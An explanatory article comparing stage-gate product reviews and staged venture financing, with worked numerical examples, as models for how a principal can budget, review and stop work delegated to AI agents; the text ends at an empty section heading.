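# Stage-gate reviews and staged venture financing as models for delegating work to AI agents

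## How product-development gates and venture tranches work

In staged funding, a funder pays for uncertain work in instalments and decides before each one whether the work should continue. Manufacturers use it for new products, and venture capitalists use it for young companies. In product development, a stage is a bounded piece of work with its own budget, and a gate is the review at which someone decides whether to fund the next stage. Venture investors stage their funding through rounds and tranches. A round is a separately negotiated investment, with a new price and often new investors. A tranche is one instalment of an investment already agreed, which the investors pay when the company meets a condition.

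In both practices, a principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf someone else acts) has to pay for work whose merit becomes clear only as it proceeds. The principal can't watch every step, and often couldn't judge the steps if it did. Paying the whole sum at the start leaves it nothing to withhold if the work goes badly, while approving every small expense would mean doing much of the work itself. Staging is a compromise in which the team works alone for a while and then returns with evidence. The principal keeps the right to stop paying, which economists call the option to abandon.

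The same problem arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools over many steps towards a goal. An agent's mandate is the goal, budget and permissions that the principal gives it. If an agent works on an open-ended goal for weeks, the principal will not read every step. As with human teams, the work may be poor, or the agent may spend its budget on a side issue. A harder case is when the agent does exactly what the principal asked, but the principal asked for the wrong thing. Suppose a charity tells an agent to increase newsletter sign-ups, and after a month they have tripled, mostly because people hope to win a prize draw. A reviewer who compares the work with the instruction will find no fault, so someone has to ask whether the instruction still makes sense.

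### Stages and gates inside a company

The best-known version of the company gate is Stage-Gate, a trademarked method that Robert G. Cooper, an emeritus professor at McMaster University, developed and still promotes. Cooper, in *The Stage-Gate Model*, takes a major project through five stages after an initial search for ideas:

1. Concept: a quick assessment of the market and the technology, mostly from desk research.
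2. Business case: research with customers, feasibility studies and financial estimates, ending in a product definition and a plan.
3. Development: detailed design, ending in a working prototype.
4. Testing and validation: field trials, user pilots and trial production runs.
5. Launch: full production and sales, until a post-launch review closes the project.

A project must pass a gate before each stage. Passing the first gate allows a little desk research on an idea, and passing the fifth allows a tested product to go to market. Spending rises from stage to stage, but so does the quality of the information. Cooper compares this to five-card stud poker, where the bets grow as more cards turn face up. Teams circle back within stages and often between them, so the process is less orderly than the numbering suggests. *Perspective* (Cooper, 2008) lists the belief that the process is linear as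 a common misconception.

Each gate has deliverables, criteria and outputs. The deliverables are the research findings, technical results, financial analyses and updated plan that the team brings. The gatekeepers, who make the decision at the gate, tell the team in advance what to bring. They use readiness criteria to judge whether the project is mature enough for the next stage, and value criteria to judge whether the opportunity is still attractive to the business. For the value criteria, Cooper recommends a scorecard alongside a risk-adjusted financial model, since the data in financial models are often uncertain or biased. The outputs are a decision and a plan. If the decision is to continue, the gatekeepers also set the budget, headcount, timeline, next deliverables and date of the next gate.

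A project can meet one kind of criteria and fail the other. Suppose a firm that makes garden pumps is developing a battery-powered model. The prototype arrives on time and passes every bench test, but in the meantime a competitor has started selling a similar pump at half the price. The project is ready for field trials but probably no longer worth doing. Gatekeepers who looked only at readiness would approve it. They would also approve the charity's newsletter agent, because it fails only on value.

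Cooper wants the gatekeepers to be senior managers from different departments who control the people and money that the next stage needs. Each gate has its own group, named in advance, but for larger projects the business's leadership team takes over from the third gate onwards. The project team also attends. Gatekeepers without a budget could approve a project but not fund it, and Cooper warns against "approval without resources".

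Cooper lists four typical decisions:

- **Go** means that the project enters the next stage with an agreed plan and the resources to carry it out.
- **Kill** means that the project ends and the gatekeepers withdraw their investment.
- **Hold** means that the project waits. The pump might be sound, for instance, while the engineers it needs are busy elsewhere until spring.
- **Recycle** means that the team goes back for more information by repeating the previous stage, as the management-training site Mind Tools explains it.

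A fifth possibility is a conditional go, in which the gatekeepers approve the next stage while a piece of evidence is still missing, on condition that it arrives later. If the pump's battery supplier has not yet confirmed a price, field trials could begin but would stop unless the supplier quoted less than a stated figure within six weeks. Cooper (1994), in *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, proposed "conditional" gates of roughly this sort as a remedy for processes that had become slow and bureaucratic. This saves time, but it depends on someone checking in week six, when the trials are already under way and the gatekeepers are no longer meeting.

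A progress report can contain the same documents as a gate, but it reviews completed tasks and spending against the schedule, and its readers don't have to decide anything. Cooper insists that gates are forward-looking meetings at which managers commit resources, and Mind Tools likewise warns against letting them turn into project reviews or milestone checks. One practical test is whether work continues if nobody makes a decision. It does after a progress report, but it stops at a gate as Cooper describes it, because the next stage has no budget until the gatekeepers provide one. Many meetings called gates may fail this test, and there are serious doubts about how many failing projects company gates end.

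### Origins and adoption

Company gates descend from the American space programme. In October 1965 NASA issued a directive on "phased project planning", which divided a project into advanced studies, project definition, design, and development and operations. According to Levine's *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (1982), the agency had been planning in phases all along. Each phase already required its own approval document, which gave Robert Seamans, then one of NASA's most senior officials, three chances to intervene. The directive was mainly meant to make practice more uniform and to give management at least one more chance to intervene.

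NASA's directive was specific about the benefits of phasing but vague about how to do it, and the detailed guidelines took until August 1968. Meanwhile, the offices that ran the agency's programmes mostly carried on as before. James Webb, the head of NASA, came to believe that he didn't know what he was approving when he signed a project document. He also complained of a "concurrence mill" that could require 25 or 30 officials to agree and sometimes took a year. To fix this, he had one official, Harold Finger, review each document and refuse to sign it if necessary. NASA already had many reviewers, but it had lacked a gatekeeper with the authority to say no and enough understanding of the work to do so.

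Cooper considers NASA's system the first generation of such processes and the stage-gate systems that companies adopted in the following decades the second. He coined the term "Stage-Gate", which he says first appeared in print in 1988.

Estimates of how many firms now use Stage-Gate vary considerably, and the highest comes from Cooper, who has the largest stake in the method. He writes that 88% of US firms involved in product development use it, and he credits a benchmarking study by the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), a membership organisation. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System* gives a figure of approximately 75% of US product developers. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) reports on an APQC study of 211 businesses, in which nearly three-quarters had some kind of formal process and 44.9% made heavy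 use of it. Even those figures probably overstate how widely firms use the method, because the researchers sent their questionnaire to APQC members with an interest in product innovation and to the mailing list of an institute that Cooper heads.

Cooper gives a figure of about 54% for firms worldwide, from a 2021 survey by the Product Development & Management Association (PDMA), a professional body. The survey's own numbers are slightly different. Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues, in *Best practices in new product development and innovation*, report that 36.8% of firms used a cross-functional stage-gate process and 21.1% used a functional phase review, a related design organised by department, for a total of 57.9%. Cooper's figure matches only the 54.2% among firms that the survey ranked below its best performers; among the best performers, the share was 65.1%. Another 15.9% of all firms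 used an agile process, which works in short repeated cycles, bringing the share with any formal process to about 74%. Only 6% of respondents came from North America, so the survey is poor evidence about American firms. The figures suggest that more than half of firms that develop products use gated processes, but that 88% is too high to rely on.

In the PDMA survey, 54% of the firms with a cross-functional stage-gate process made mostly hardware and 10% made mostly software. Knudsen and colleagues point out that both phase reviews and stage-gate processes began as methods for physical goods without software components. An AI agent works through software, where a team can change course in an afternoon and one stage is harder to separate from the next than a prototype is from a production run.

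### Venture rounds and tranches

Venture capitalists stage their money without Cooper's stage-gate system. The most detailed study of how they do it is Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), which examines the contracts behind 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 US venture capital firms. Most of these deals date from 1996 to early 1999, so practice may have changed since, but the basic mechanisms are the same.

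Kaplan and Stromberg define a round as a set of contracts agreed on a particular date. Typically one investor leads the round by negotiating the terms, and others join on the same terms; the median investment involved four venture firms. When the money runs low, the company needs another round and has to negotiate from scratch. The 119 companies had completed 358 rounds by May 1999, about three each. This works without a gate written into the contract, because a company that still spends more than it earns has to come back for more money, and it comes back sooner if an investor provides less.

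Tranches let investors make a funding decision within a round. The investors commit a sum, pay part of it at closing and hold the rest until the company meets a stated condition, called a milestone. Kaplan and Stromberg found this arrangement in 14.6% of the 213 rounds (about 31) and in 20.4% of companies' first rounds. In two cases the investors paid just 5% of the commitment up front. Some milestones were results, such as a completed clinical test, an approved patent or a level of net revenue. More often they were actions, such as hiring a new chief executive or finishing a business plan that the board then approved. In the large majority of rounds, though, the investors set no such condition, and the next real decision about funding came with the next round.

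The main difference between a tranche and a new round is price. A tranche's contract sets the price and the condition for payment in advance. In a new round, as Kaplan and Stromberg note, neither the price nor the terms are set in advance, so the founders can seek funding from new investors. A new investor has no earlier decision to defend and will lose its own money if it judges badly, which makes it a more independent judge than any existing shareholder. But the existing investors can fund the next round themselves, and venture firms often invest with the same partners repeatedly, so a new investor may have worked with the existing ones before.

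Releasing a tranche seldom involves an outsider, because the parties who signed the contract decide whether the company has met the condition. Patents and board approval are partial exceptions. If the condition is a patent, the patent office decides whether to grant it, but its examiners don't judge whether the company should get more money. If the condition is board approval, the decision can be somewhat independent. In 61% of the rounds, neither the investors nor the founders held a majority of the board, so directors whom both sides had agreed on held the deciding votes. Even then, the directors are deciding whether the company did what the contract required. If it did, the investors normally owe the money, even if the market for the product has collapsed since they signed.

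In Cooper's terms, a tranche mostly tests readiness, while a new round also reassesses value. If a principal uses only tranches with an AI agent and releases more budget at each milestone, it gets a decent check on whether the agent is doing what it was told. The charity with the prize-draw subscribers would still keep paying, because that check doesn't cover whether the work is worth funding.

Stopping also works differently in each arrangement. A company can move the staff of a cancelled project to other work, and a start-up that raises no new round eventually runs out of cash even if no one orders it to close. An agent's passwords and scheduled jobs can stay active after its budget runs out, so the principal has to remove them. In the table below, the entries for company gates and venture deals describe existing practice, while those for the AI mandate describe what a principal would need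 to arrange.

| | What the recipient gets | Evidence | Who decides | What stopping means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company gate** | Budget, people and time for the next stage | Deliverables specified in advance, judged on readiness and value | Senior managers who control the resources | The project ends; its staff and unspent money go back to the firm |
| **Venture round** | New money at a newly negotiated price | The company's results so far and its prospects | A lead investor, new or existing, and those who join it | The founders look for other investors, sell the company or close it |
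| **Venture tranche** | The next instalment, on terms already fixed | Proof that the company reached the milestone | The existing investors, sometimes with the board | The investors keep the instalment; the company lives on the cash it has |
| **AI mandate** | More budget or time, or wider permissions | The agent's work, records of its actions and a fresh look at the goal | The principal, or a reviewer whom the principal appoints | The principal cuts the budget, withdraws permissions and shuts down anything still running |

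## Choosing how much to release before the next review

A funder that releases money in stages has to decide how far the work should go before the first review. A small release limits the loss if the project goes badly, but it may produce too little evidence to judge the project by. Made-up numbers help show how much depends on that evidence.

### What a gate is worth

Suppose a project costs $1 million in its first stage and another $9 million to finish. It has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it pays $25 million. Otherwise it pays nothing, and nobody knows at the start which kind it is.

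If the funder commits the whole $10 million at once, it can expect to get back 30% of $25 million, or $7.5 million. It would lose $2.5 million on average, so it should turn the project down.

Now suppose the funder adds a gate after the first stage, and the gate never errs. The funder always spends the first million. In 30% of cases the project passes, and the funder spends another $9 million to receive $25 million, a gain of $16 million. In the other 70% the funder stops and spends nothing more. The average result is 0.3 × 16 − 1, or a gain of $3.8 million. The project and its odds are unchanged, so the whole improvement of $6.3 million comes from not spending $9 million in the 70% of cases where the project is bad.

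Real gates make mistakes. Suppose this one passes 90% of good projects, so that one good project in ten suffers a false stop, meaning that the gate ends a project that would have succeeded. Call the gate's catch rate k: this is the share of the failing projects reaching the gate that it stops. Good projects now bring in 0.3 × 0.9 × 16, or $4.32 million on average, and subtracting the cost of the first stage leaves $3.32 million. Each bad project that slips through costs another $9 million, and this happens in 0.7 × (1 − k) of all cases. The average value of the project, in millions of dollars, is therefore:

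value = 3.32 − 6.3 × (1 − k)

With a catch rate of 80%, the project is worth $2.06 million. At 10%, it loses $2.35 million, almost as much as with full commitment. It breaks even at about 47%.

The gate with the 10% catch rate passes 90% of good projects and 90% of bad ones, so its decisions contain no information about which projects are good. It still does $150,000 better than full commitment, but only because it cancels a tenth of projects at random, which helps when the average project loses money. If the average project makes money, the same gate does worse than full commitment. The table compares the original project with one that has a 60% chance of being good and is otherwise identical.

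| Average gain or loss, in $ millions | 30% chance of being good | 60% chance of being good |
|---|---|---|
| No gate (full commitment) | −2.50 | +5.00 |
| Gate passes 90% of good projects, stops 10% of bad ones | −2.35 | +4.40 |
| Gate passes 90% of good projects, stops 47% of bad ones | about 0 | +5.73 |
| Gate passes 90% of good projects, stops 80% of bad ones | +2.06 | +6.92 |
| Perfect gate | +3.80 | +8.60 |

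Staging is therefore worthwhile only if the gate stops projects that are failing. For the safer project, the gate must catch about 27% of bad cases before it is better than no gate. A funder would refuse the riskier project if it had to commit $10 million at the start, but begins it because a first stage of $1 million looks affordable. If the gate then passes nearly everything, the funder ends up paying for a project it would have rejected.

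The same arithmetic is useful for deciding how strict the gatekeepers should be. For the riskier project, raising the catch rate by one percentage point is worth $63,000, while one more point of false stops costs $48,000, so it makes sense to be fairly strict. For the safer project, the figures are $36,000 and $96,000, so the gatekeepers should let doubtful cases continue.

It also gives a first answer to how large the first stage should be. If a perfect gate came only after $3 million of the $10 million, the riskier project would be worth $2.4 million instead of $3.8 million, because the funder would spend more on bad projects before stopping them. So if the evidence is equally good, the smaller stage is better. But evidence usually costs money. Suppose that $1 million of work lets the gate stop half of the bad projects, while $3 million lets it stop 95% of them, and that it passes 90% of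 good projects either way. The project is then worth about $0.2 million with the smaller stage and about $1.6 million with the larger one. The first stage should be as small as possible while still producing evidence that could change the decision.

### Why funders stage their money

In the example, ignorance is the only problem. In practice, the people who receive the money also have their own interests, and economists have proposed several reasons why staging might help with that too.

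*Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, 1997) combines the two problems. In its model, the only way to find out whether a project is good is to spend money on it. A good project has some chance of succeeding in each period, and a bad one never succeeds. Each period without a success makes it less likely that the project is good, until another payment is no longer worthwhile.

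Suppose that each period costs $400,000, that a success pays $10 million, and that the project is initially as likely to be good as bad. A good project has a 20% chance of succeeding in any period, and a bad one never succeeds. The first payment buys a 10% chance of $10 million, which is worth $1 million, so the investor should make it. The probability that the project is good falls to 44% after one failure and 39% after two. It is worth paying until that probability drops below 20%, because at 20% the expected return on the next payment is exactly $400,000. The investor should therefore fund at most seven attempts.

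But the founder controls the money, and the investor can't see what she does with it. She could keep the $400,000 or not work very hard. She will only work honestly if her share of the expected payoff is at least $400,000, and the investor needs another $400,000 to break even. If they negotiate each payment separately, the expected payoff has to cover the cost twice, so funding stops when the probability falls below 40%. That happens after two attempts, five fewer than is efficient. In the model's notation, the efficient cut-off is c/R and the round-by-round cut-off is 2c/R, where R is the payoff and c is the cost of each unit of success probability ($2 million here).

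A long-term contract helps because the investor can take a larger share of any early success and in return fund the later periods at an expected loss. Even then, funding may stop too early. If the founder secretly does nothing for a period, the investor sees no success and becomes more pessimistic. The founder knows she didn't try, so she is as hopeful as before and can try again with the next payment. The longer the investor has promised to keep paying, the more attractive it is for her to delay, and the larger the share she needs to start work now.

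Short stages aren't necessarily bad. Bergemann and Hege distinguish short-term financing, in which the founder has to find money on the open market each period, from staged financing under a longer agreement. In their basic model, where the only news is a final success, the timing of payments makes no difference once the contract gives the founder the right incentives. Staging becomes the best arrangement when the project produces intermediate results. The founder then has to deliver one before she gets more money, which leaves her less room to delay. The model also implies that investors should monitor most closely when the work generates the most information, typically just before the next financing stage.

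A lack of results is evidence against a project only if someone did the work. If an AI agent spent its month on a side issue, the reviewer learns very little about whether the goal is achievable. The reviewer therefore needs to know how the agent spent its budget before drawing any conclusion from the results.

In the first model, a long wait without success is a reason to stop. Bergemann, Hege and Peng's *Venture Capital and Sequential Investments* models a different kind of project, in which a venture succeeds if it finishes before hitting a limit it cannot pass. Nobody knows beforehand where that limit is. Each step completed without trouble makes success more likely, because fewer places remain where the limit could be. That is a reason to let the releases grow as the work advances, as they do in Cooper's stages.

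*Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999) starts from a different problem: the founder may threaten to leave. Suppose an investor pays the full $10 million at the start and only the founder can finish the product. Once the money is spent, she can demand a bigger share, since the investor may lose everything if she leaves. Even if she sincerely promises not to do this, nothing holds her to it. An investor who foresees this will refuse to pay up front, even when the venture would have been profitable for both.

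Staging reduces the problem because early rounds create collateral for later ones. After the first round there might be a patent or a working prototype that the investor could sell or hand to someone else. That weakens the founder's threat, so the investor can risk more money. Smirnov and Wait (2007), in *Staged Financing with a Variable Return*, extend the theory by letting collateral grow in any pattern. They find that some profitable projects may still go unfunded, even if the founder has money of her own.

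An AI agent has no ownership share to bargain over, so the threat doesn't carry over in this form, but the idea about collateral does. If each stage ends with something that a person or another agent could use, the principal loses less by stopping there. If a stage ends with a half-migrated database, the principal loses a lot by stopping, and a reviewer who knows this will be tempted to approve the next stage regardless of the evidence.

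A third group of theories concerns effort on both sides. Venture capitalists often help to run the company, for instance by recruiting managers or introducing customers. Repullo and Suarez (1998), in *Venture Capital Finance*, model a venture with a start-up stage and an expansion stage. After the start-up stage, everyone learns how profitable the product could be, but no court could verify it, so the first contract can't include a rule for when to continue. In the expansion stage, the chance of success depends on the efforts of both the founder and an adviser, and neither can observe the other's. The model multiplies the two efforts in a way that prevents either from fully replacing the other. If both count equally and both are 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of success is 64%. If the adviser's effort drops to 0.16, the chance halves to 32%, and if the adviser does nothing, it falls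 to zero.

Both therefore need a large enough share of the proceeds to make the effort worthwhile, and anything promised to a passive investor comes out of those shares. This is why Repullo and Suarez want the adviser to supply the expansion money too, and so become the venture capitalist. First-stage financing affects the second stage for the same reason, since the first investor's claim leaves less to motivate the people doing the later work. The best design in their model pays that investor mostly when profits are very high and there is plenty to share.

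Repullo and Suarez assume staged finance rather than derive it from their model. They justify it by arguing that a founder who enjoys running her company would continue however poor its prospects were, so an investor who had already handed over the expansion money could face prohibitive losses. That argument supports keeping the decision away from the founder, but it doesn't show that the investor will decide well.

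Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005) point out in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication* that an investor who controls the second round can exploit the founder. If the existing investor declines to take part, outsiders will suspect something is wrong and probably stay away, so the founder has to accept whatever terms the existing investor offers. She knows this from the beginning and works less hard because she expects to keep less of what she creates.

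Fluck and colleagues compared several arrangements by solving a two-stage model numerically over a wide range of inputs. When one investor could dictate the later terms, the lost effort often outweighed the benefit of being able to stop, and both sides would have done better with all the money paid at the start. When new investors joined the later round on competitive terms, staging always beat paying everything up front, and the original investor gained too, despite holding a smaller share. The model is simplified and assumes nobody minds risk, so these results don't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that staging works best if the person who can stop the project can't also rewrite the terms in their own favor.

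### When investors use more rounds

If these theories are right, investors should release money in smaller steps where founders are harder to watch and failed companies leave less to sell. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested this on a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. Gompers used three measures of how exposed an investor was likely to be:

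- **Asset tangibility** is the share of an industry's assets that consists of physical things such as buildings and machines. An investor can inspect these, and can sell them if the company fails.
- **The market-to-book ratio** compares what the stock market thinks companies are worth with the value of their assets in the accounts. A high ratio usually means that much of the value lies in future growth, which depends on choices that managers have yet to make.
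- **R&D intensity** is the amount companies spend on research and development relative to their size. Research-heavy companies tend to own specialised knowledge and equipment that would be worth much less to anyone else.

As expected, investors monitored companies more often where tangible assets made up a smaller share of total assets, where market-to-book ratios were higher and where companies spent more on research. They also concentrated their investments in early-stage and high-technology companies, where outsiders know least. Gompers concludes that venture capitalists gather information periodically and keep the option to stop funding companies with little chance of going public.

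This is good evidence about when investors choose to review more often, but weaker evidence about whether the reviews help, because reviews that approved everything could follow the same schedule. The measure of tangibility is also an industry ratio, so it describes a start-up's industry better than the start-up itself.

*The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing* (Tian, 2011) comes closer to testing whether staging helps. The paper uses the distance between investor and company as a measure of how hard the company was to monitor. More distant investors invested in more rounds, with less time between them and less money in each. More staging was associated with a greater likelihood of going public, better operating performance in the year of the public offering and better survival afterwards, but only for companies far from their investors.

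Investors might stage their better companies differently, which would make staging look more useful than it is. Tian used several statistical methods to address this, and the findings held up. Formal rounds seem to substitute for watching the work directly. An investor who lives a flight away may learn a lot from an extra round that would add little for someone who can visit every week.

A later study, *Ethnic Ties in US Venture Capital Stage Financing* (Ding, 2018), fits this reading. It found that investors who shared an ethnicity with the founder used fewer rounds, waited longer between them and put in more each time. The pattern was stronger when investor and founder were in different cities or the investor lacked expertise in the industry. Presumably a shared background gave investors information, or confidence, that they would otherwise have sought through more frequent rounds. It is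 hard to tell from the data which it was, and misplaced confidence would produce the same pattern.

The principal's expertise matters as well as its distance. A principal that can open an AI agent's records at any time is like a nearby investor in Tian's sense. But one that doesn't understand those records is more like a distant investor, and has more to gain from stopping the work at intervals and asking someone competent to assess it.

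Some evidence also supports the theory that investors stage funding because founders might walk away. In a job-market paper on US venture capital, Meng finds that investors put in smaller sums for shorter periods when founders have better opportunities elsewhere. Meng relies on differences in state rules on non-compete agreements, which limit people's freedom to leave for a rival, because neither investors nor founders chose those rules. Meng presents this as the first empirical evidence for the theory, so others still need to confirm it.

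*Staged financing of start-ups* (Witt and Brachtendorf, 2006) studied a sample of German start-ups and found no support for the idea that investors stage financing to control founders. The transaction costs of staging and the way it shifts risk mattered instead. Staging leaves the founder with more of the risk that the market or the company's prospects will worsen before the next payment, although she may get cheaper capital in return. German investors may have behaved differently from American ones, or theories about control may explain less than the American results suggest. Either way, the costs of staging seem large enough to influence what people do.

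### What small stages cost

The most obvious drawback of raising money every few months is that it takes up much of the founders' time, which they can't then spend building their product. Roth (2018), in *Flexibility Versus Agency*, adds several less obvious drawbacks. Employees may want higher pay to join a company that could soon run out of cash. Suppliers and customers are warier of signing contracts with it. And if conditions change suddenly, a company with only the minimum in the bank can't respond quickly.

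Roth weighs this against the risk of releasing too much. Founders seldom return unspent money, even when the evidence favors stopping, and may spend it on comforts or pet projects. The best balance in Roth's model depends on how much the parties will learn by the next review. The funder should hold back most of the money until then if they will learn a lot. If they will learn very little, waiting isn't worth the trouble, and the funder may as well pay most of it at the start.

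Suppose the charity with the newsletter agent from the first section needs a month to find out whether new subscribers open the newsletter. If it held weekly reviews, the first three would show only the number of sign-ups, which would look excellent, and only the fourth would show whether subscribers opened the newsletter. It would do better to release a small budget, wait the month and then look at what the subscribers did. The charity could cut the budget to make the stage cheaper, but if it cut the time, the review would come too early to be useful.

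Roth's model also shows how a large first release can weaken the next gate. Suppose evidence after the first stage of the $10 million project cuts the chance of success to 24%. The expected payoff is now $6 million, and finishing costs $9 million, so the project should stop. But if the founders raised $5 million at the start and still have $4 million of it, they need only $5 million more, which new investors will provide because they can expect $6 million in return. The project continues at an expected loss of $3 million because nobody deciding on the second round counts the leftover $4 million as a cost. A principal can avoid this by counting an agent's unspent budget as part of the cost of continuing.

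A staged project may also fail to get later funding for reasons unrelated to its merits. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) call this financing risk in *Financing Risk and Innovation*. In the worked example, a gate that catches 80% of bad projects gives a value of $2.06 million. If there is a 50% chance that no money is available for the projects it passes, the value falls to $0.53 million.

Investors can protect a company from a later funding shortage by giving it more money at the start. But as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out, this reduces the value of being able to stop, and that loss is greatest for the projects that most need a gate. They expect early investors who fear a shortage to move towards less innovative companies. They also suggest that extremely novel technologies may need a period of unusually plentiful funding to get through their early stages.

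Later funders sometimes invest less than a company needs. Pianeselli, using a large dataset of US venture investments, estimates that the financial crisis of 2007–2009 left later-stage companies with a funding gap of 20% to 30%. Investments in the youngest companies mostly grew or showed no significant change. A company that had passed its early reviews could therefore be worse placed to raise money than one that had just started.

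It is harder to measure how fear of such a shortage affects the work itself. Chen's conference poster, *Financing Risk and Startup Growth*, measures financing risk for 148,880 US venture-backed start-ups by using language models to classify news articles as implying limited, neutral or sufficient future funding. Chen's first prediction is that financing risk reduces innovation, especially more novel innovation. News coverage can reflect a general mood as well as a real shortage, so even a clear correlation would need careful interpretation.

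Problems at the later rounds may also affect which projects get started. In a job-market paper that fits a model to British data, Parry attributes two-thirds of the gap in start-up entry between the UK and the US to financing conditions, and none of it to the quality of projects. British start-ups struggle to reach the late-stage rounds, and Parry argues that existing public support would do more good there. In the model, these difficulties are mildest for projects that finish quickly and have many potential buyers, which helps to explain why venture capital favours software and services. Parry estimates that without the difficulties, the share of venture-backed start-ups in software and services would fall from 61% to 53%, with science-based companies making up the difference. These estimates depend on the model, but it is plausible that people will choose work that produces early results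 if every release depends on them.

One response is for investors to promise to tolerate early failure. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf study this promise in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*. It attracts founders who dislike the prospect of being cut off, but an investor who makes it gives up part of the option to abandon the project. The investor has to charge for that, and has to charge more for more experimental projects, some of which can't afford it. The $10 million project is an extreme case. It loses $2.5 million on average if the investor has promised to fund it to the end, so no sensible investor would start it on those terms, but an investor with a strict and accurate gate could. If all investors compete by promising patience, there may be nobody left to fund the most radical work.

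Releasing money in smaller amounts helps only if the investor would actually stop funding a failing company. McGrath, a strategy scholar, describes research by Isin Guler in which venture investors became less likely to stop funding poorly performing companies as the rounds went on. Investors who behave like this still have to negotiate frequently and still make founders nervous, but they get little of the benefit of staging.

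A principal that is an agent's only funder can avoid some of this. It can set aside the later $9 million at the beginning, so that a good project doesn't end because the budget was spent elsewhere, and still refuse to release the money at the gate. But the reserved money can't be used for anything else in the meantime. The principal may also be tempted to regard the money as already spent, and would then probably let the project through.

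## Writing the conditions for continuing

A principal can more easily refuse to release reserved money if it has decided beforehand what would justify the release. Its conditions can cover the schedule and budget, what the team must hand over, or whether the project is still worth finishing. These are easy to confuse because a healthy project usually meets all of them at once.

### On schedule, delivered and worth finishing

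For the garden pump from the first section, a schedule condition might require the prototype to arrive by June and cost no more than $400,000, and a deliverable condition might require it to run for 500 hours on the test bench. A value condition would require that the firm can expect to earn more from the pump than it still has to spend on it. The pump could meet the first two conditions and fail the third, because a rival had undercut its price.

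Cooper argues that only the value condition justifies more money. Many firms track projects with traffic lights and continue by default while the light is green, meaning the project is on time and within budget. Cooper calls this a poor reason to keep spending, because the business case may have changed.

This seems right, but the other conditions are still useful. A late project usually has more work left and will start selling later, and both reduce its value. Gatekeepers also can't judge demand if nobody has done the customer research. Schedules and deliverables are evidence for a decision about value, and gatekeepers who treat them as the decision itself can continue a bad project or cancel a good one. If the pump's prototype cost $600,000 instead of $400,000, the extra $200,000 is gone whether or not the firm continues. The overrun matters only as a sign that the next stage may go over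 budget too, and a firm that automatically cancelled the pump because of it might lose a good product.

Gatekeepers probably rely on schedules because dates are easy to check. Value has to be forecast, and the people best placed to forecast it often want the project to continue. The charity with the newsletter agent could confirm in a minute that the agent stayed within budget and reached its sign-up target. To apply a value condition, it would have to compare the cost per actual reader with the cost of finding readers some other way.

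### Scorecards and the Productivity Index

Most firms estimate a project's value as its net present value (NPV), which is its expected earnings minus its costs, with later money counted for less. Cooper pairs these estimates with a scorecard because they are usually unreliable before development starts, when firms make the most important decisions.

After the team presents, each gatekeeper rates the project on a short list of criteria, usually from 0 to 10 or 1 to 5. Cooper suggests seven criteria. Everyone's scores then go up on a screen, and the gatekeepers discuss the differences before deciding. In Cooper's example, a project passes with 65 points out of 100.

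Cooper reports that such models have predicted the outcomes of new products with up to 83% accuracy before development. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the products failed. Cooper also cites a PDMA estimate that only one in four projects entering development becomes a commercial success. If the tested products succeeded at the same rate, a scorecard that always predicted failure would be 75% accurate without identifying any of the successes.

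A total can also hide a fatal weakness. Suppose a project scores 8 out of 10 on six criteria and 0 on the seventh, which is whether customers want it. It has 48 points out of 70, or 69%, and passes. A firm that uses a scorecard should therefore name a few criteria that a project must meet regardless of its total. Averaging scores across gatekeepers causes a similar problem. A 90 from the head of engineering and a 40 from the head of sales average exactly 65, which hides the useful information that the head of sales doesn't expect to sell the product.

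Cooper proposes tracking a project over time with the Productivity Index, which is the value still to be gained from the project divided by the resources still to be spent on it. Resources are measured in whatever is scarce, usually person-days or dollars. Money and time already spent don't count. The figures below for the pump are made up.

| | Value still to be gained | Person-days left | Productivity Index |
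|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | $6 million | 600 | $10,000 per person-day |
| Halfway, as planned | $6 million | 300 | $20,000 per person-day |
| Halfway, after the competitor's launch | $1.5 million | 400 | $3,750 per person-day |

The last row doesn't include the 300 person-days already spent. Someone at the gate will probably mention them, but they don't show that the pump is worth anything.

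At $3,750 per person-day, finishing the pump is still better than leaving the engineers idle. But if another project could gain $9,000 from each of the same 400 days, it would bring in $3.6 million, against $1.5 million for the pump, and the firm should stop the pump or put it on hold. Cooper recommends ranking projects by the index for this reason. A large project can have the highest NPV in the firm and still be a poor use of people. In one of Cooper's examples, a company had 26 full-time staff for 16 major projects that needed 60.7. It ranked the projects, kept the top six and put the other ten on hold, which tripled the staff on five of the six it kept. The example illustrates the method well but isn't evidence that those products sold better.

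In the table, the index was due to double by the halfway point without any good news, because less work would remain. A rising index therefore doesn't show by itself that a project is going well, and gatekeepers have to compare it with the forecast for that date. Cooper does this with a one-year project called Delta, which started at about $16,700 per person-day. Around the seventh month, customers were lukewarm about early prototypes and some tasks took longer than planned. The index dipped when it was forecast to rise, which triggered an immediate go/kill meeting.

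A more serious weakness is that both numbers usually come from the team. A team that says every month that only 20 days of work remain could report an index of $75,000 on the damaged pump project for a year. One defence is to keep the old estimates and compare them with how long the work actually took.

### Red flags between gates

If the next gate is six months away, a project can lose its purpose in the first month and still spend the remaining five months' budget. Cooper addresses this with red flags, conditions that oblige the project leader to report trouble at once. These include a significant fall in expected sales or profit, a missed schedule, an overspent budget, a technical obstacle or the loss of a key product feature. A process manager then discusses the problem with the leader and alerts the gatekeepers, who may call an emergency gate.

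These triggers need numerical thresholds. Almost every project falls behind schedule at some point, and gatekeepers who get a flag each time will soon stop reading the flags. A threshold such as "more than four weeks late" or "expected sales down by a quarter" would be easier to act on. The rule also relies on project leaders to report the news most likely to end their own projects.

Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, suggest that gatekeepers watch the project themselves. A dashboard would show punctuality, updated economic value, the likelihood of success and the Productivity Index daily, and gatekeepers would call a review when the figures worsened. Cooper and Zhao found no existing dashboard that continuously supports decisions about new products, so the proposal is untested. Someone would also still have to estimate the value used in the index.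 With an AI agent, software could flag spending without asking the agent, but it could not detect that newsletter subscribers only wanted a prize unless the charity had arranged to measure that.

### Milestones in venture contracts

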